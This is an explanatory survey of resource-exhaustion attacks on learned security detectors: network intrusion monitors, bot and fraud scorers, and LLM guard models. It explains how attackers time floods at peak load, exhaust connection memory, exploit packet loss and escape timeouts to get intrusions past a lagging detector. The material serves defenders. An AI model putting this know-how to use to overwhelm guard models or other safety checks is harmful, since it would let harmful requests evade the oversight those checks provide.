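# Resource-exhaustion attacks on machine-learning security detectors

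## Learned detectors and the attacks that overload them

A learned detector is a trained model that scores traffic, files, transactions or text as harmful or harmless. Banks, network operators, websites and chatbot companies use such models to screen what reaches their systems. A resource-exhaustion attack uses up the time and computing power that a detector needs to reach a verdict. Any detector can inspect only so many requests per second. An attacker who exceeds that limit may slip a harmful request through while inspection lags, or may halt the protected service if nothing can pass without inspection. Network-security researchers described such attacks in the 1990s, against monitors that used hand-written rules.

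A network intrusion detector inspects the traffic on a network link and raises an alert, or cuts the connection, when the traffic resembles a break-in. A bot scorer estimates whether a program or a person sent a web request. Cloudflare (2025), which carries web traffic for other companies' sites, runs a machine-learning model that gives a bot score to every request crossing its network, and site owners write rules that admit or block visitors by that score. A fraud scorer scores payments in a similar way. A guard model is a language model used only to label what users send to a larger language model, and often the larger model's replies, as safe or unsafe.

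### From request to verdict

The model is only one part of a detector. *CATO* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes the whole path for network traffic. The detector first captures packets, the small pieces in which data crosses a network. Packets from many connections arrive mixed together, so the detector groups them by connection and puts them back in order. It then computes numerical features of each connection, such as the mean packet size, the bytes transferred and the duration. The model, perhaps a random forest (a collection of decision trees that vote) or a neural network, turns these features into a prediction. Depending on the prediction, the system raises an alert, blocks or reroutes the connection, or hands it on for closer analysis.

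Each of these steps takes processor time and memory and can develop a backlog, so an attacker can overload the detector without overloading the model. The resources a detector needs are also hard to predict from its design. Wan and colleagues built a classifier that recognises internet-connected devices from their traffic, and measured 3,200 versions of its pipeline, covering every combination of six candidate features with every waiting time from 1 to 50 packets. Waiting for 50 packets and computing one set of features took less time than waiting for 30 and computing another. The measurements took five days and would have taken over 7,000 years with 25 candidate features, so the team wrote software that tests only selected pipelines. In the best cases, the pipelines it found handled 3.7 times as much traffic without loss as those produced by popular feature-selection methods, and also predicted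 better. Two intrusion detectors with the same accuracy may therefore take very different amounts of traffic to overload.

With a guard model, most of the work happens in the model itself, because a prompt arrives more or less whole and needs little reassembly. According to *GLiGuard* (2026), the leading guard models have 7 to 27 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model, a rough guide to how much arithmetic each request takes). Those models also write their verdict as text, one word fragment at a time, which adds delay. GLiGuard itself has 0.3 billion parameters and scores a text for safety and for 14 categories of harm in a single pass. The paper reports up to 16 times the throughput of the large guards at comparable accuracy on nine benchmarks. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) also trades size against delay, offering a model of 0.8 billion parameters that runs on every request and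 one of 4 billion for operators who accept more delay to catch more ambiguous or deceptively worded prompts.

The effect of slowing a detector depends on where it is placed. An inline detector holds each request until it reaches a verdict, so slowing it delays traffic. An offline detector processes records afterwards. A passive monitor reads a copy of the traffic as it passes, so when it falls behind, it delays nothing but misses some of the traffic.

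A detector's *capacity*, written C, is the number of requests it can inspect per second. Its *headroom* is C minus the current legitimate load, so an attack needs less traffic at a busy hour. The *deadline* is the longest the system will wait for a verdict. According to Wan and colleagues, many network applications must react in under a second. The deadline can be even stricter for a guard model that checks a chatbot's replies, because the user sees each reply as it is being written. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025) criticizes existing guards for needing the complete reply before they can judge it. By then the user may have read the harmful part, so even an accurate verdict can come too late.

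### Wrong verdicts and late verdicts

An attacker can defeat a detector by making it give wrong answers or by making it respond too late. The US standards institute NIST (2025) draws this distinction in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. An *integrity violation* makes a system fail its objectives and produce the predictions the attacker wants, as when a malware author edits a program until the model scores it harmless. An *availability breakdown* disrupts other users' or processes' timely and reliable access to the system. NIST's availability attacks include energy-latency attacks, which increase the computation a model uses to answer and require only the ability to send it queries. Anyone who can load a web page protected by a bot detector can send queries to that detector.

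The NIST taxonomy fits detectors a little awkwardly. A detector's loss of availability becomes a loss of correctness for the system that relies on it, because a model that would have caught 99 of 100 harmful requests catches none of the ones it never inspects. NIST also leaves attacks on the platforms beneath AI systems to conventional cybersecurity. An attacker who sends a detector too many ordinary requests therefore probably falls outside the taxonomy, while one who sends a few requests that need unusually heavy computation falls inside it, even though both leave the defender with the same backlog.

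Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses*, point out that an attack that increases the computing resources a model uses may leave its prediction unchanged, often by design. An operator who monitors accuracy but not running time may therefore miss the attack.

### Paxson's overload attack

The classic account of the late verdict comes from Vern Paxson, who built a monitor called Bro at the Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in the mid-1990s. Bro passively watched the 100-megabit link between the outside world and several thousand machines. It used no machine learning, only rules that the site's staff wrote in a special language. In *Attacks on the monitor*, a section of the Bro paper that appeared in 1998, Paxson (1997) observed that earlier tests of intrusion detectors had checked whether a system recognises the attacks it claims to recognise. He knew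 of no published discussion of attackers deliberately subverting the detector, apart from some remarks on monitors that fail to keep up under high load.

He sorted such attacks into three classes. A subterfuge attack misleads the monitor about the meaning of the traffic, which makes it a correctness attack in today's terms. A crash attack disables the monitor through a programming fault or by using up its memory or disk. An overload attack, defined in the paper's next part, *Overload attacks*, aims to overburden the monitor until it can't keep up with the data stream it must process. The attacker first drives the monitor to the point of overload, then attempts an intrusion that the monitor would ordinarily detect. The monitor misses the intrusion, or at least has a non-negligible probability of missing it, because it no longer tracks all the data it needs.

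When a network monitor reads packets more slowly than they arrive, a buffer holds the surplus. Once the buffer is full, the monitor misses the next packets, perhaps including the ones that would have identified an intruder. Paxson notes that a traffic spike is unlikely to coincide with a break-in by chance, but in *Bro*, the fuller 1999 version of the paper, he points out that an attacker can overload the monitor during the break-in. The two events are then no longer independent, so multiplying their small probabilities doesn't give the chance that they coincide. Paxson asked designers to assume that attackers will eventually know the monitor's techniques and have its source code, and wrote that to ignore this "is to build a house of cards".

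Bro's design limited what such an attacker could gain. Its lowest layers saw the most traffic and did the least work on each packet, and they passed only part of that traffic to the layers above, which did more work. Paxson considered it easy to load the system with packets that pass the fixed filter at the bottom. Making the next layer produce a mass of events was harder, because he had kept the processing for each event small. Forcing the monitor to write large amounts to disk was harder still, since an outsider did not know which events a given site chose to log. A guard model that runs on every prompt has no comparable barriers, so an attacker's first message reaches the neural network.

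Paxson also gave the attacker a reason to hesitate. Someone who does not know the monitor's power cannot be sure of having exceeded it, and if the monitor still has room, it will catch the intrusion. From this he drew a defensive rule, to leave some doubt about the monitor's exact power and typical load. Overloads are noisy as well. They leave traces, which a successful subterfuge does not, and Bro reported at regular intervals how many packets it had received and how many it had dropped. (That tells the operator that the monitor went blind for a while, though not what passed in the meantime.)

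An attacker's uncertainty about whether a detector is overloaded probably protects an inline learned detector less than it protected Bro. Bro did not delay packets, so senders could not observe its load, whereas an inline detector adds delay to every response, and the sender can time the responses. Developers have also published the weights of several guard models, including Qwen3Guard and HaloGuard 1.0, so anyone can measure on their own hardware how much computation a given input requires. The attacker still cannot see how many copies the operator runs or how busy they are at a given hour. The risk of being caught deters only attackers with something to lose, which may not include someone using a throwaway chatbot account.

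### What the attacker wants

Paxson's attacker wants to blind the detector long enough to get an intrusion past it. This period can be short, but the intrusion must happen during it.

Other attackers use the detector to shut out legitimate users. Paxson credits Thomas Ptacek and Timothy Newsham, who published at the same time as he did, with describing a denial of service that exploits a monitor's own defensive measures. If a monitor terminates suspicious connections, an attacker can use it to terminate innocent ones. This works only where the detector's verdict, or the lack of one, has automatic consequences, so it does not work against a monitor that only writes alerts.

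An outage at Cloudflare on 18 November 2025 shows how much harm a failing inline detector can do. A database change filled the file that lists the bot model's features with duplicates, pushing it past a fixed limit of 200 features and causing the bot-scoring software to fail. On the newer version of Cloudflare's system, all traffic that depended on the scorer received an error page. The older version kept running but gave every request a bot score of zero, so sites that blocked bots by score turned away large numbers of real people. Customers whose rules did not use the score were unaffected. Most traffic recovered after about three hours. Cloudflare's engineers at first suspected a flood of hostile traffic, but neither an attacker nor heavy load caused the failure, so the outage is little evidence of how easily anyone could overload a bot scorer.

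An overload can blind a detector or lock out its users, depending on whether the system lets unjudged requests through (fails open) or blocks them (fails closed). An attacker may also aim to run up the defender's bill, which requires neither outcome. Gu and colleagues describe the amount of computation a language model uses on a query as something the attacker now controls, and cite a report of one innocuous-looking prompt that set off tens of thousands of tokens of reasoning. If the defender rents more machines whenever load rises, the detector keeps up and users see no change, but the defender pays more. An attacker with this aim doesn't need to strike at a busy hour or follow up with an intrusion.

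For a long time, research on attacks against learned detectors dealt almost entirely with wrong verdicts. *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* (Rosenberg, Shabtai and colleagues, 2021; first version 2020) listed resource exhaustion among the gaps. The survey divided availability attacks into two types. In the first, the attacker fools the classifier into treating legitimate traffic as malicious, so that the system blocks it. Researchers had already carried out such attacks on security classifiers. In the second, the attacker uses up the system's resources. Such attacks are common elsewhere in security, where floods of traffic take down websites and zip bombs (small archives that unpack to an enormous size) overwhelm the programs that open them. Rosenberg and colleagues found no adversarial attacks of this second type on security models, but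 they thought it "only a matter of time". They pointed to sponge examples, which are inputs that take 10 to 200 times the usual resources to classify, and guessed that the first security version would be an executable file that takes a malware classifier very long to judge.

The same survey warns that the overhead of defences against wrong verdicts matters more for security classifiers than for image recognition, because security classifiers usually work in real time. One defence it lists is an ensemble, in which several classifiers judge each input together. Unless its members are smaller than the model they replace, an ensemble multiplies the work per request and lowers C by the same factor. Resource exhaustion has since become a research topic of its own, which Gu and colleagues surveyed in September 2026. Most of that research concerns vision systems for vehicles, networks that adapt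 their amount of computation to the input, and language models, and only a small part concerns security detectors.

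## Why an attack at peak demand needs less traffic

An attacker who wants to overload a detector doesn't have to supply all the traffic, because legitimate users already supply most of it. If the detector can inspect C requests per second and legitimate users send B(t) at time t, the attacker must add

R = C − B(t)

requests per second to reach the limit. R is the headroom. The formula treats every request as costing the same work and treats C as fixed. Real detectors only roughly meet either condition.

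Suppose a detector can inspect 10,000 requests per second, and legitimate users send it 4,000 per second in the quiet hours and 9,000 at the peak. An attacker needs 6,000 extra requests per second to fill it in the quiet hours, but only 1,000 at the peak. Legitimate traffic slightly more than doubles between the two, while the attack traffic needed falls to a sixth. If legitimate traffic at the peak rose by another 500 requests per second, an increase of less than 6%, the attack traffic needed would halve to 500 requests per second.

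*Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022), a study of outages at cloud companies, derives a more general form of the same condition. A system can become overloaded when a sudden rise in load and any sudden loss of capacity add up to at least its normal spare capacity. Lost capacity therefore counts as much as added traffic, so if a tenth of the machines behind the example detector fail at peak demand, legitimate traffic alone uses all the remaining capacity.

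An online shop can hardly follow Paxson's advice to keep attackers unsure of its typical load, because it advertises its sales. Most websites also have an evening peak that is easy to guess.

### Late verdicts below the limit

Verdicts start to come late well before the load reaches C. The simplest model of this delay is the M/M/1 queue. Requests arrive independently and at random (a Poisson process), and a single server inspects them one at a time in order of arrival. Inspection times are also random, with an average of 1/C, or 0.1 milliseconds for the example detector.

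If a detector can inspect C requests per second and receives L per second, a new request has on average L/(C − L) requests ahead of it. With a capacity of 10,000, that is nine requests at a load of 9,000, 99 at 9,900 and 999 at 9,990. At a load of 9,000, a new request therefore waits on average for ten inspections, including its own, which take 1 millisecond. In general, the mean response time is 1/(C − L), and the share of verdicts that miss a deadline d is exp(−(C − L) × d).

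| Total load per second | Attacker adds at peak | Attacker adds off-peak | Mean response time | Verdicts later than 20 ms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9,000 | 0 | 5,000 | 1 ms | about 2 in a billion |
| 9,900 | 900 | 5,900 | 10 ms | about 14% |
| 9,990 | 990 | 5,990 | 100 ms | about 82% |

The last 90 requests per second of an attack do far more damage than the first 900. To keep late verdicts to 1% or less, an operator must keep spare capacity, C − L, above ln(100)/d, which is about 230 requests per second for a deadline d of 20 milliseconds. This margin does not depend on C, so a detector with a capacity of 10,000 requests per second can run at almost 98% of capacity and still meet the target, while one with a capacity of 1,000 must leave nearly a quarter unused.

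These are long-run averages, and a queue takes longer to reach them as the load approaches its limit. The example settles within several seconds at 9,900, but takes several minutes at 9,990. An attacker with only a minute would do better to push the load well past C, where the delay grows even without random variation.

### Bursts and batches

Real requests tend to arrive in bursts. Engineers measure burstiness with the coefficient of variation (CV), the standard deviation of the gaps between requests divided by the mean gap. Poisson arrivals have a CV of 1, and burstier traffic has a higher CV. *ServeGen* (2025), an analysis of production requests to language models, found CVs above 1 in many workloads, though one workload stayed steady for a whole day. In the data from *A Year in LLM Serving* (2026), most models had bursty traffic, and busy periods tended to follow other busy periods.

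A standard approximation for heavily loaded queues multiplies the wait by half the sum of two squared CVs, one for arrivals and one for inspection times. If arrivals have a CV of 2 and inspection times a CV of 1, the factor is 2.5. At a load of 9,900, the example detector would then deliver about 45% of its verdicts late instead of 14%, and meeting the 1% target would require spare capacity of about 575 requests per second instead of 230. Long busy spells make delays worse than these estimates, because the approximation treats each gap between arrivals as independent of the last. *An Approximate Queueing Model of LLM Inference Serving for SLO-Driven Autoscaling* (2026) uses Poisson arrivals to keep its formulas simple, and notes that its predicted waits are too short under bursty traffic and that the error grows near saturation.

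*EAServe* (2026) measured the effect of burstiness directly by sending two requests per second to LLaVA-34B, a model that takes images as well as text, and changing only how bursty the arrivals were. Raising the CV from 1 to 2 cut throughput by 3%, but the 99th-percentile wait for the first piece of the answer rose from 10.2 to 16.5 seconds. An operator watching only throughput would have barely noticed the change. These measurements come from chat and image models, and detectors may see different traffic. However, a guard model that checks a chatbot's prompts receives them as users send them, so its traffic is probably bursty too.

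On graphics processors, C depends on batch size, because they work much faster on many inputs at once. *Queueing Analysis of GPU-Based Inference Servers with Dynamic Batching* (Inoue, 2019) cites measurements of an image classifier on a Tesla V100 processor, which handled 476 images per second one at a time and 6,275 per second in batches of 128. Each batch takes about 1.9 milliseconds of fixed time plus about 0.14 milliseconds per image, so a bigger batch spreads the fixed time over more images. When requests pile up, the server puts more of them into the next batch and processes more images per second.

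Batching absorbs some of a flood, but only up to a ceiling of roughly 6,950 images per second, where the fixed time becomes negligible. Inoue derived a simple upper bound on the mean delay, which simulations and tests on real processors followed closely except near the limit. With the V100's figures, the bound is about 5 milliseconds at 40% of the ceiling, 29 at 90% and 290 at 99%. The tenfold increase from 90% to 99% also occurs in the M/M/1 queue, but the delays here start higher, and at 90% the bound already exceeds a 20-millisecond deadline.

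Batching also makes spare capacity harder to measure. Inoue found that the processor is busy nearly all the time even at moderate load, because small batches are inefficient, so utilization is a poor guide to how much more traffic it can handle. Capacity can also fall under load. A Tesla T4 lowers its clock speed to stay within its 70-watt power limit, and its measured delays exceeded the formula's predictions from a fairly low load onwards.

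Operators have a reason to run servers close to their limit despite the risk. In Inoue's model, the energy spent per image falls as the load rises, so a server uses the least energy per image when it runs as near its limit as the deadline allows. Huang and colleagues describe operators of large services knowingly running them at loads where a shock could bring them down, because doing so is more efficient.

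### The backlog after a burst

Suppose an attacker sends the example detector 6,000 extra requests per second for 60 seconds and then stops.

Off-peak, the total is exactly 10,000 requests per second, which the detector can just keep up with on average. Because requests arrive at random intervals, a queue of perhaps a thousand would still form, causing a delay of about a tenth of a second. That misses the deadline, but the queue clears within a fraction of a second once the burst ends.

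At the peak, normal and attack traffic total 15,000 requests per second, 5,000 more than the detector can process. A backlog of 200 requests uses up the 20-millisecond deadline, so verdicts are late within 0.04 seconds of the start of the attack. After a minute, 300,000 requests are waiting, and a new request waits 30 seconds. If the attack stops then, the detector can clear only 1,000 requests per second from the backlog while handling normal traffic, so clearing it takes 300 seconds.

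If A exceeds the headroom R, the backlog from a burst of A requests per second lasting T seconds takes T × (A − R)/R seconds to clear once the burst ends. A smaller R makes the backlog both larger and slower to drain. In the example, one minute of attack causes almost six minutes of late verdicts. The attacker sends 360,000 requests, and about 3.2 million legitimate requests arrive while verdicts are late. In Paxson's overload attack, the attacker sends the flood first and then the intrusion, which here could come several minutes after the flood has stopped.

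This arithmetic assumes that every request stays in the queue until the detector has inspected it. A system that abandons late requests doesn't build up this queue, but it needs a rule for handling them.

In *Predicting the Resource Consumption of Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, Dreger, Feldmann and colleagues measured what happens as a passive monitor's limited buffer fills. They ran Bro, Paxson's monitor, on a busy live link with settings chosen to overload the processor in single peaks. With a 20-megabyte buffer, Bro lost no packets in a spike where one second of traffic took 2.5 seconds to process. It first dropped packets after a spike of more than 4 seconds. The loss came six seconds after the traffic that caused the overload, when the buffer was full and Bro was more than 5.5 seconds behind, so the packets it missed were later ones.

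Dreger and colleagues add that how many seconds of traffic a buffer can hold depends on how much traffic is still to come. At a peak, a buffer of fixed size therefore fills sooner and empties more slowly. They measured a monitor that runs hand-written rules, but any learned detector that reads from a packet buffer has the same problem.

### Overload that continues after the attack

The clearing time above also holds only if legitimate users behave as before. But shoppers often press the button again when a payment hangs, and programs resend failed requests automatically. A *metastable failure* is an overload that sustains itself after its original cause has gone, usually through such retries.

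Suppose, as a simplification, that each client of the example detector resends a failed request once. If every request fails during a burst at peak demand, the legitimate load doubles to 18,000 requests per second, and the detector stays overloaded indefinitely, even after the attack stops. If the same burst comes off-peak, the doubled load is only 8,000 per second, which the detector can handle, so it recovers after a brief delay.

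According to Huang and colleagues, a system will always recover if its normal load is below a threshold, which is its capacity divided by the largest factor by which the feedback can multiply the load or shrink the capacity. For the example detector, the threshold is 5,000 with one retry and 3,333 with two, and even the quiet-hour load exceeds 3,333. Above the threshold, a lasting failure is possible, and whether it happens depends on the size and length of the shock.

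Researchers tested this on a database running on three servers. Clients sent about 6,200 successful requests per second, waited 3 seconds for each and retried up to four times. The researchers cut the main server's processor time for a few seconds instead of adding traffic.

- A 78% cut for 10 seconds caused a brief dip.
- An 80% cut for 10 seconds caused a failure that never ended during the 500-second run. Attempted requests rose to about 20,000 per second, and successful ones fell to about 600.
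- An 80% cut for 9 seconds let the database recover.
- An 80% cut for 10 seconds also let it recover when the normal load was about 4,200 requests per second.

The last two results are useful to a defender because either ending the shock one second sooner or running at about 30% less load was enough to avoid the failure. They also mean that an operator can't easily predict which shocks a system will survive.

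A memory shortage, like retries, can keep a service overloaded after traffic falls. During a peak-load test at Twitter on a busy day, longer queues in one service used up its memory. The service then spent more of its time clearing unused data, which lengthened the queues further. Engineers cut the load repeatedly, but too few requests succeeded until they restarted the service. A learned detector that keeps a record of each open connection in memory could plausibly enter the same cycle.

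Huang and colleagues found 22 metastable failures at 11 organisations by reading hundreds of incident reports and adding the Twitter case. Retries sustained more than half of them, and load spikes helped to set off about 35%. Outages most commonly lasted 4 to 10 hours. *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (2025), written by employees of a large cloud provider, calls these failures rare and reports that ordinary safeguards prevent or soften the vast majority of failures in the public cloud. The incidents affected databases, storage and network services, and none of those listed involved a learned detector. The risk to a detector depends partly on how the system handles late verdicts. Clients have a reason to retry if a late verdict blocks or delays them, but not if the system lets the request through.

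### How a peak affects accuracy

A peak can also make a detector less accurate, regardless of load. During a sale, many customers are new, buy quickly, and reload pages repeatedly to get scarce items. A model trained mostly on ordinary weeks may mistake some of them for bots or thieves. If it wrongly flags 0.1% of legitimate requests, it flags 4 per second in the example's quiet hours and 9 per second at the peak. If unfamiliar behaviour triples the error rate at the peak, it flags 27 per second. An operator losing sales that fast may raise the score at which the detector blocks requests, which also lets more attacks through.

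This mechanism is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. Chiodi (2025), in *Peak Season Isn’t a Season. It’s the World You Operate In*, a blog post from the content-delivery and security company Akamai, lists tightening rate limits among firms' usual preparations for a peak, which is a step in the opposite direction. However, a firm could tighten its rate limits and loosen its fraud scores at the same time.

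Attack traffic is also harder to notice at peak demand. To bring the example detector to a load of 9,900, the attacker has to raise total traffic by about 148% in the quiet hours but by only 10% at the peak. An alarm that goes off when traffic is 50% above normal would detect the attack only in the quiet hours.

The anti-bot company Netacea reports in *How Bots Exploit Seasonal Bot Traffic to Bypass Defenses* that sophisticated bots avoid the early morning, when a spike would stand out in the logs, and follow shoppers' daily rhythm, which builds from about 7 a.m. to an evening peak. It says attackers become bolder on days like Black Friday. Netacea also describes one group that tried to imitate the daily cycle while copying data from a retailer's site, but ran on a 16-hour day and was easy to spot. The post gives no counts, and Netacea sells bot protection, but the anecdote suggests that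 at least one group shaped its traffic to imitate people's daily activity.

### Do attackers time their strikes?

Chiodi reports that Akamai saw far more scraping (automated copying of product and price data) than expected during the 2025 holiday season, including Black Friday and Cyber Monday, some of it by AI-powered harvesters. She also describes 2025 floods against login and checkout pages that totaled 113 billion requests and reached more than 8 million per second. She does not connect those floods to busy hours. An attacker with that much traffic would hardly need to wait for a busy hour, because 8 million requests per second is 800 times the example detector's capacity, whether its headroom is 1,000 or 6,000 requests per second. Timing matters to attackers whose resources are closer in size to the headroom.

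Chiodi writes in the post that attackers don't follow retail calendars, but later says that businesses fail at the busiest times because attackers know that is the easiest time to break them. She offers no data for either claim, and the post is marketing for Akamai's services.

Official warnings about the timing of attacks concern ransomware, in which criminals encrypt a victim's files and demand payment. The main one, *Ransomware Awareness for Holidays and Weekends* (2021), from the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA, reports an increase in highly damaging attacks on holidays and weekends. That year, attackers hit an energy company before Mother's Day weekend, a meat producer over Memorial Day weekend, and an IT firm over the Fourth of July weekend. The attack on the IT firm affected hundreds of other organisations. CISA repeated the warning that November in *Reminder for Critical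 Infrastructure to Stay Vigilant Against Threats* (2021).

Three striking cases don't show how common the pattern is. The FBI received 2,084 ransomware complaints in the first seven months of 2021, but the advisory does not give the number that involved weekend attacks. Weekends make up two days in seven, so a fair number of attacks would fall on them by chance.

The advisory's explanation also concerns staffing rather than computing power. Holidays may give attackers a head start because security and IT staff are at limited capacity for an extended time. The load on an office network probably also falls during holidays, which leaves an automatic detector with more spare capacity than on a working day. Attackers who want to act while nobody is watching would therefore often choose the opposite time from those who want to overload a detector.

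The two motives, high demand and absent staff, overlap when people are part of the detector. If a model passes uncertain payments to human reviewers, review capacity falls when they go home, so the headroom at that stage can shrink without any rise in traffic. Black Friday combines both conditions for an American shop because it falls on a holiday weekend, when the shop has the most customers and many office staff are away. A rise in attacks that weekend can't show which condition attracted the attackers.

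None of these accounts describes an attacker who timed an attack for when a detector was short of computing power. Netacea describes bots whose operators choose busy hours to avoid notice, while the FBI and CISA describe ransomware gangs that choose quiet hours to avoid staff. A bot that runs in the evening to hide among shoppers still reaches the detector when it has the least spare computing power, so the bot's operator may benefit from late verdicts without having planned for them. The victim's traffic logs would probably look the same whether or not the operator had planned it.

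## Flooding a detector with cheap requests

If sending a request takes *a* units of resources and inspecting it takes *c*, a flood of N requests uses aN of the attacker's resources and cN of the defender's, so the ratio c/a is the same for a flood of any size. Sending usually means copying some bytes onto a network, while inspecting can mean reassembling a connection, computing its features and running a model. An attacker who uses hijacked machines pays almost nothing, because the machines' owners pay for the electricity and bandwidth.

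A larger model raises c but not a, because a prompt has the same length whichever model processes it. Based on the throughput reported for GLiGuard, overloading one of the large guards might take only a sixteenth as many prompts as overloading GLiGuard on the same hardware.

*ML Defender (aRGus NDR)* (2026) describes an open-source learned detector for network traffic, built for organisations with few resources. When its developers tested it on a virtual machine by replaying traffic at 33 to 38 megabits, or about 10,000 packets, per second, the detection program alone kept about 3.2 processor cores busy. Many home connections can upload that much, and replaying stored packets takes little computing. A better-tuned detector would need less computing, but still more than the sender.

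### Which part of the pipeline fills up first

The first stage is packet capture, where a passive monitor needs a large buffer because it can't ask senders to slow down. Limmer and Dressler point out in *Adaptive Load Balancing for Parallel IDS on Multi-Core Systems using Prioritized Flows* that storing ten seconds of traffic from a 10-gigabit link takes 12.5 gigabytes, while a web server needs only a few kilobytes to hold a waiting request.

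Packets can also go missing before they reach the detector's machine. *Operational Experiences with High-Volume Network Intrusion Detection*, by Dreger, Feldmann and colleagues, describes running Bro in 2004 on university networks in Munich and Berkeley. At Berkeley, network equipment merged the traffic of several routers into a single feed, which could exceed the gigabit per second that the monitor could receive. Some packets arrived twice, and others never arrived, so adding processors to the detector would not have recovered them.

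Many small packets are harder to handle than a few large ones carrying the same data, because much of the work at this stage is done once per packet. The Munich network averaged 44,000 packets per second, so a monitor that handles them one at a time has about 23 microseconds for each. Bro sometimes spent hundreds of milliseconds on one packet, because a new connection had made its connection table too full and it stopped to build a bigger one while thousands more packets arrived. Dreger and colleagues fixed this by having Bro move a few entries to the bigger table with each packet.

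A flood can also exhaust a detector's memory. To compute a connection's features, the detector must store data about it, such as a running byte count, until it reaches a verdict or times out. The number of stored connections equals the arrival rate of new connections multiplied by how long the detector keeps each one. In Munich, up to 4,000 new connections arrived per second. Bro stored at least 240 bytes for each, about 1 kilobyte on average, and 6 to 8 kilobytes when it decoded web traffic.

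A flood from random forged addresses hit one chat server on that network, peaking at 35,000 packets per second. Suppose each packet seems to open a new connection, and the detector waits for 50 packets before running its model and forgets a connection after 60 seconds of silence. The forged connections never send a second packet, so each stays in memory for the full minute. At the peak rate, the detector would hold 2.1 million connections, or 2.1 gigabytes at 1 kilobyte each. With the smallest packets Ethernet allows, the flood would need only about 24 megabits per second.

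Dreger and colleagues reduced this memory use by storing only 36 bytes until both ends of a connection had sent something. In the example, that would cut 2.1 gigabytes to 76 megabytes. The change helps against forged sender addresses, but not against an attacker who uses real machines and completes each connection.

Discarding connection records sooner also saves memory, but it can make the detector miss attacks. Bro originally kept each record until it saw the connection close properly, so that an attacker could not escape detection by pausing halfway through an attack. On a six-day recording of ordinary traffic, this used up the 1 gigabyte of available memory after two and a half days and crashed the monitor. A 30-minute limit on silent connections solved the problem, but an attacker who learns the limit knows how long to pause to escape detection.

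In a network detector with a small model, inference may be the fastest step. ML Defender's developers put it at 0.5 microseconds per connection, enough for 2 million connections per second on one core. They measured a ceiling of 9,000 to 11,000 packets per second and attribute it to the virtual network card, but after the replay ended, the detection program kept clearing its queue at full speed for several minutes. A queue that long builds up only when traffic arrives faster than the program can process it, so the program was probably already too slow for what the card delivered. The developers cite the queue as evidence that the buffer absorbed the burst, which it did, but the last verdicts must have come minutes late.

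Such measurements are scarce. According to Wan and colleagues, researchers test most machine-learning methods for network traffic on recordings and measure accuracy, not speed. The detector in *Passive Hybrid Network-Based Intrusion Detection System (Hybrid-NIDS) Combining Suricata and Random Forest* (2026) pairs hand-written rules with a random forest. Its published timings cover only the model, not the extraction of connection features, and its developers have yet to measure its maximum throughput or how many packets it drops under load. Even a measured maximum can be misleading. Dreger and colleagues found that as Bro's analysis went deeper, the time to process 10,000 packets varied more, with the standard deviation rising from 0.016 to 0.060 seconds. A detector can therefore fall behind at a rate it handles easily on average.

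The people who review alerts can handle far less work than any of the machines. *Detecting Data Exfiltration through I2P Anonymity Networks* (2026) describes a model that detects traffic to I2P, a network that hides who is communicating with whom. The model wrongly flags 0.006% of harmless connections, or about 60 an hour on a network with a million connections an hour. The paper calls this a reasonable number to investigate. If each alert takes five minutes, reviewing them is full-time work for five people. At the same error rate, the example detector would produce about 1,900 false alerts an hour at its peak of 9,000 legitimate requests per second.

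*Deep Learning for Contextualized NetFlow-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) links this problem to the base-rate fallacy, the mistake of judging a detector by its error rate while ignoring how rare attacks are. If 10 of a million connections are attacks, and the model catches all 10 but also flags 60 harmless connections, 60 of its 70 alerts are false. A flood of harmless-looking requests makes this worse, even if every machine can handle the load. But the number of extra alerts may not grow in proportion to the flood. If the requests are nearly identical, the model will probably flag either almost all of them or almost none.

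### The effect of partial packet loss

A detector that loses half its packets can miss far more than half the attacks it would otherwise detect. Suppose it needs k packets of a connection to recognise an attack, and each packet survives independently with probability p. All k survive with probability p^k, which is about 6% when p = 0.5 and k = 4.

Wan and colleagues note that designers commonly have a model look at the first 10, 50 or 100 packets of a connection, with little justification for the choice. If the model looks at 50 packets, losing 1% of packets leaves only about 61% of connections complete. An incomplete connection may still get the right verdict, because a learned detector seldom needs every packet. If half the packets go missing at random, the average packet size hardly changes, but the total bytes halve and the average gap between packets roughly doubles. A model trained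 on complete traffic would then receive values that may match a different kind of connection.

Limmer and Dressler measured how packet loss affects Snort, a widely used detector with hand-written rules. They replayed about 68 minutes of traffic from their university and discarded packets at random. With half the packets gone, Snort missed 62% of the events in TCP traffic, which carries most web pages and email. TCP receivers acknowledge the data they get, and Snort commonly accepts data only once it has seen an acknowledgment. If two acknowledgments follow the data, the chance of catching the data and at least one of them is 0.5 × 0.75, or 37.5%, so Snort would miss 62.5%. In traffic that needs no acknowledgment, Snort missed no more events than the packet loss alone would predict.

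The evidence for learned detectors comes from *Where to Sample* (Amado, Pereira and colleagues, 2024). Operators of very fast links often let a detector see only a sample of packets, which has much the same effect as losing the rest. Amado and colleagues tested two learned detectors on 84 recorded attacks and found cases where detection collapsed when they sampled packets before computing the features. Their own system computes approximate features over all packets inside a network switch, then passes on only a sample of the results. It kept detecting attacks while sending the model about a thousandth as many records, and its approximate features of all the traffic could give better detection than exact features of a sample.

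When a buffer overflows, it usually drops a run of consecutive packets rather than random ones, so a short connection tends to be kept or lost whole. The share of complete connections then lies between p^k and p, which is between 6% and 50% in the first example. Limmer and Dressler used the same effect when they kept each machine's traffic together for at least ten seconds. With 85% of packets discarded, Snort reported 44% more TCP events than under random loss.

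### Adding machines

A defender can respond to a flood by adding machines, which cloud software does automatically. Kubernetes, the usual software for running programs in the cloud, can start more copies of a program when the existing ones are busier than a set target and shut some down when demand falls.

New copies take time to start. If the example detector receives 5,000 requests per second more than it can handle and new machines need two minutes to start, 600,000 requests will be waiting when the machines are ready. Larger models take longer to load. A guard model with 27 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 54 gigabytes and needs almost a minute to load at 1 gigabyte per second. GLiGuard, with 0.3 billion parameters, would take less than a second.

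The flood may be over by then, leaving the defender paying for idle machines. *Exploiting Kubernetes Autoscaling for Economic Denial of Sustainability* (Chamberlain, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) cites an industry report that most denial-of-service floods in 2021 lasted only minutes.

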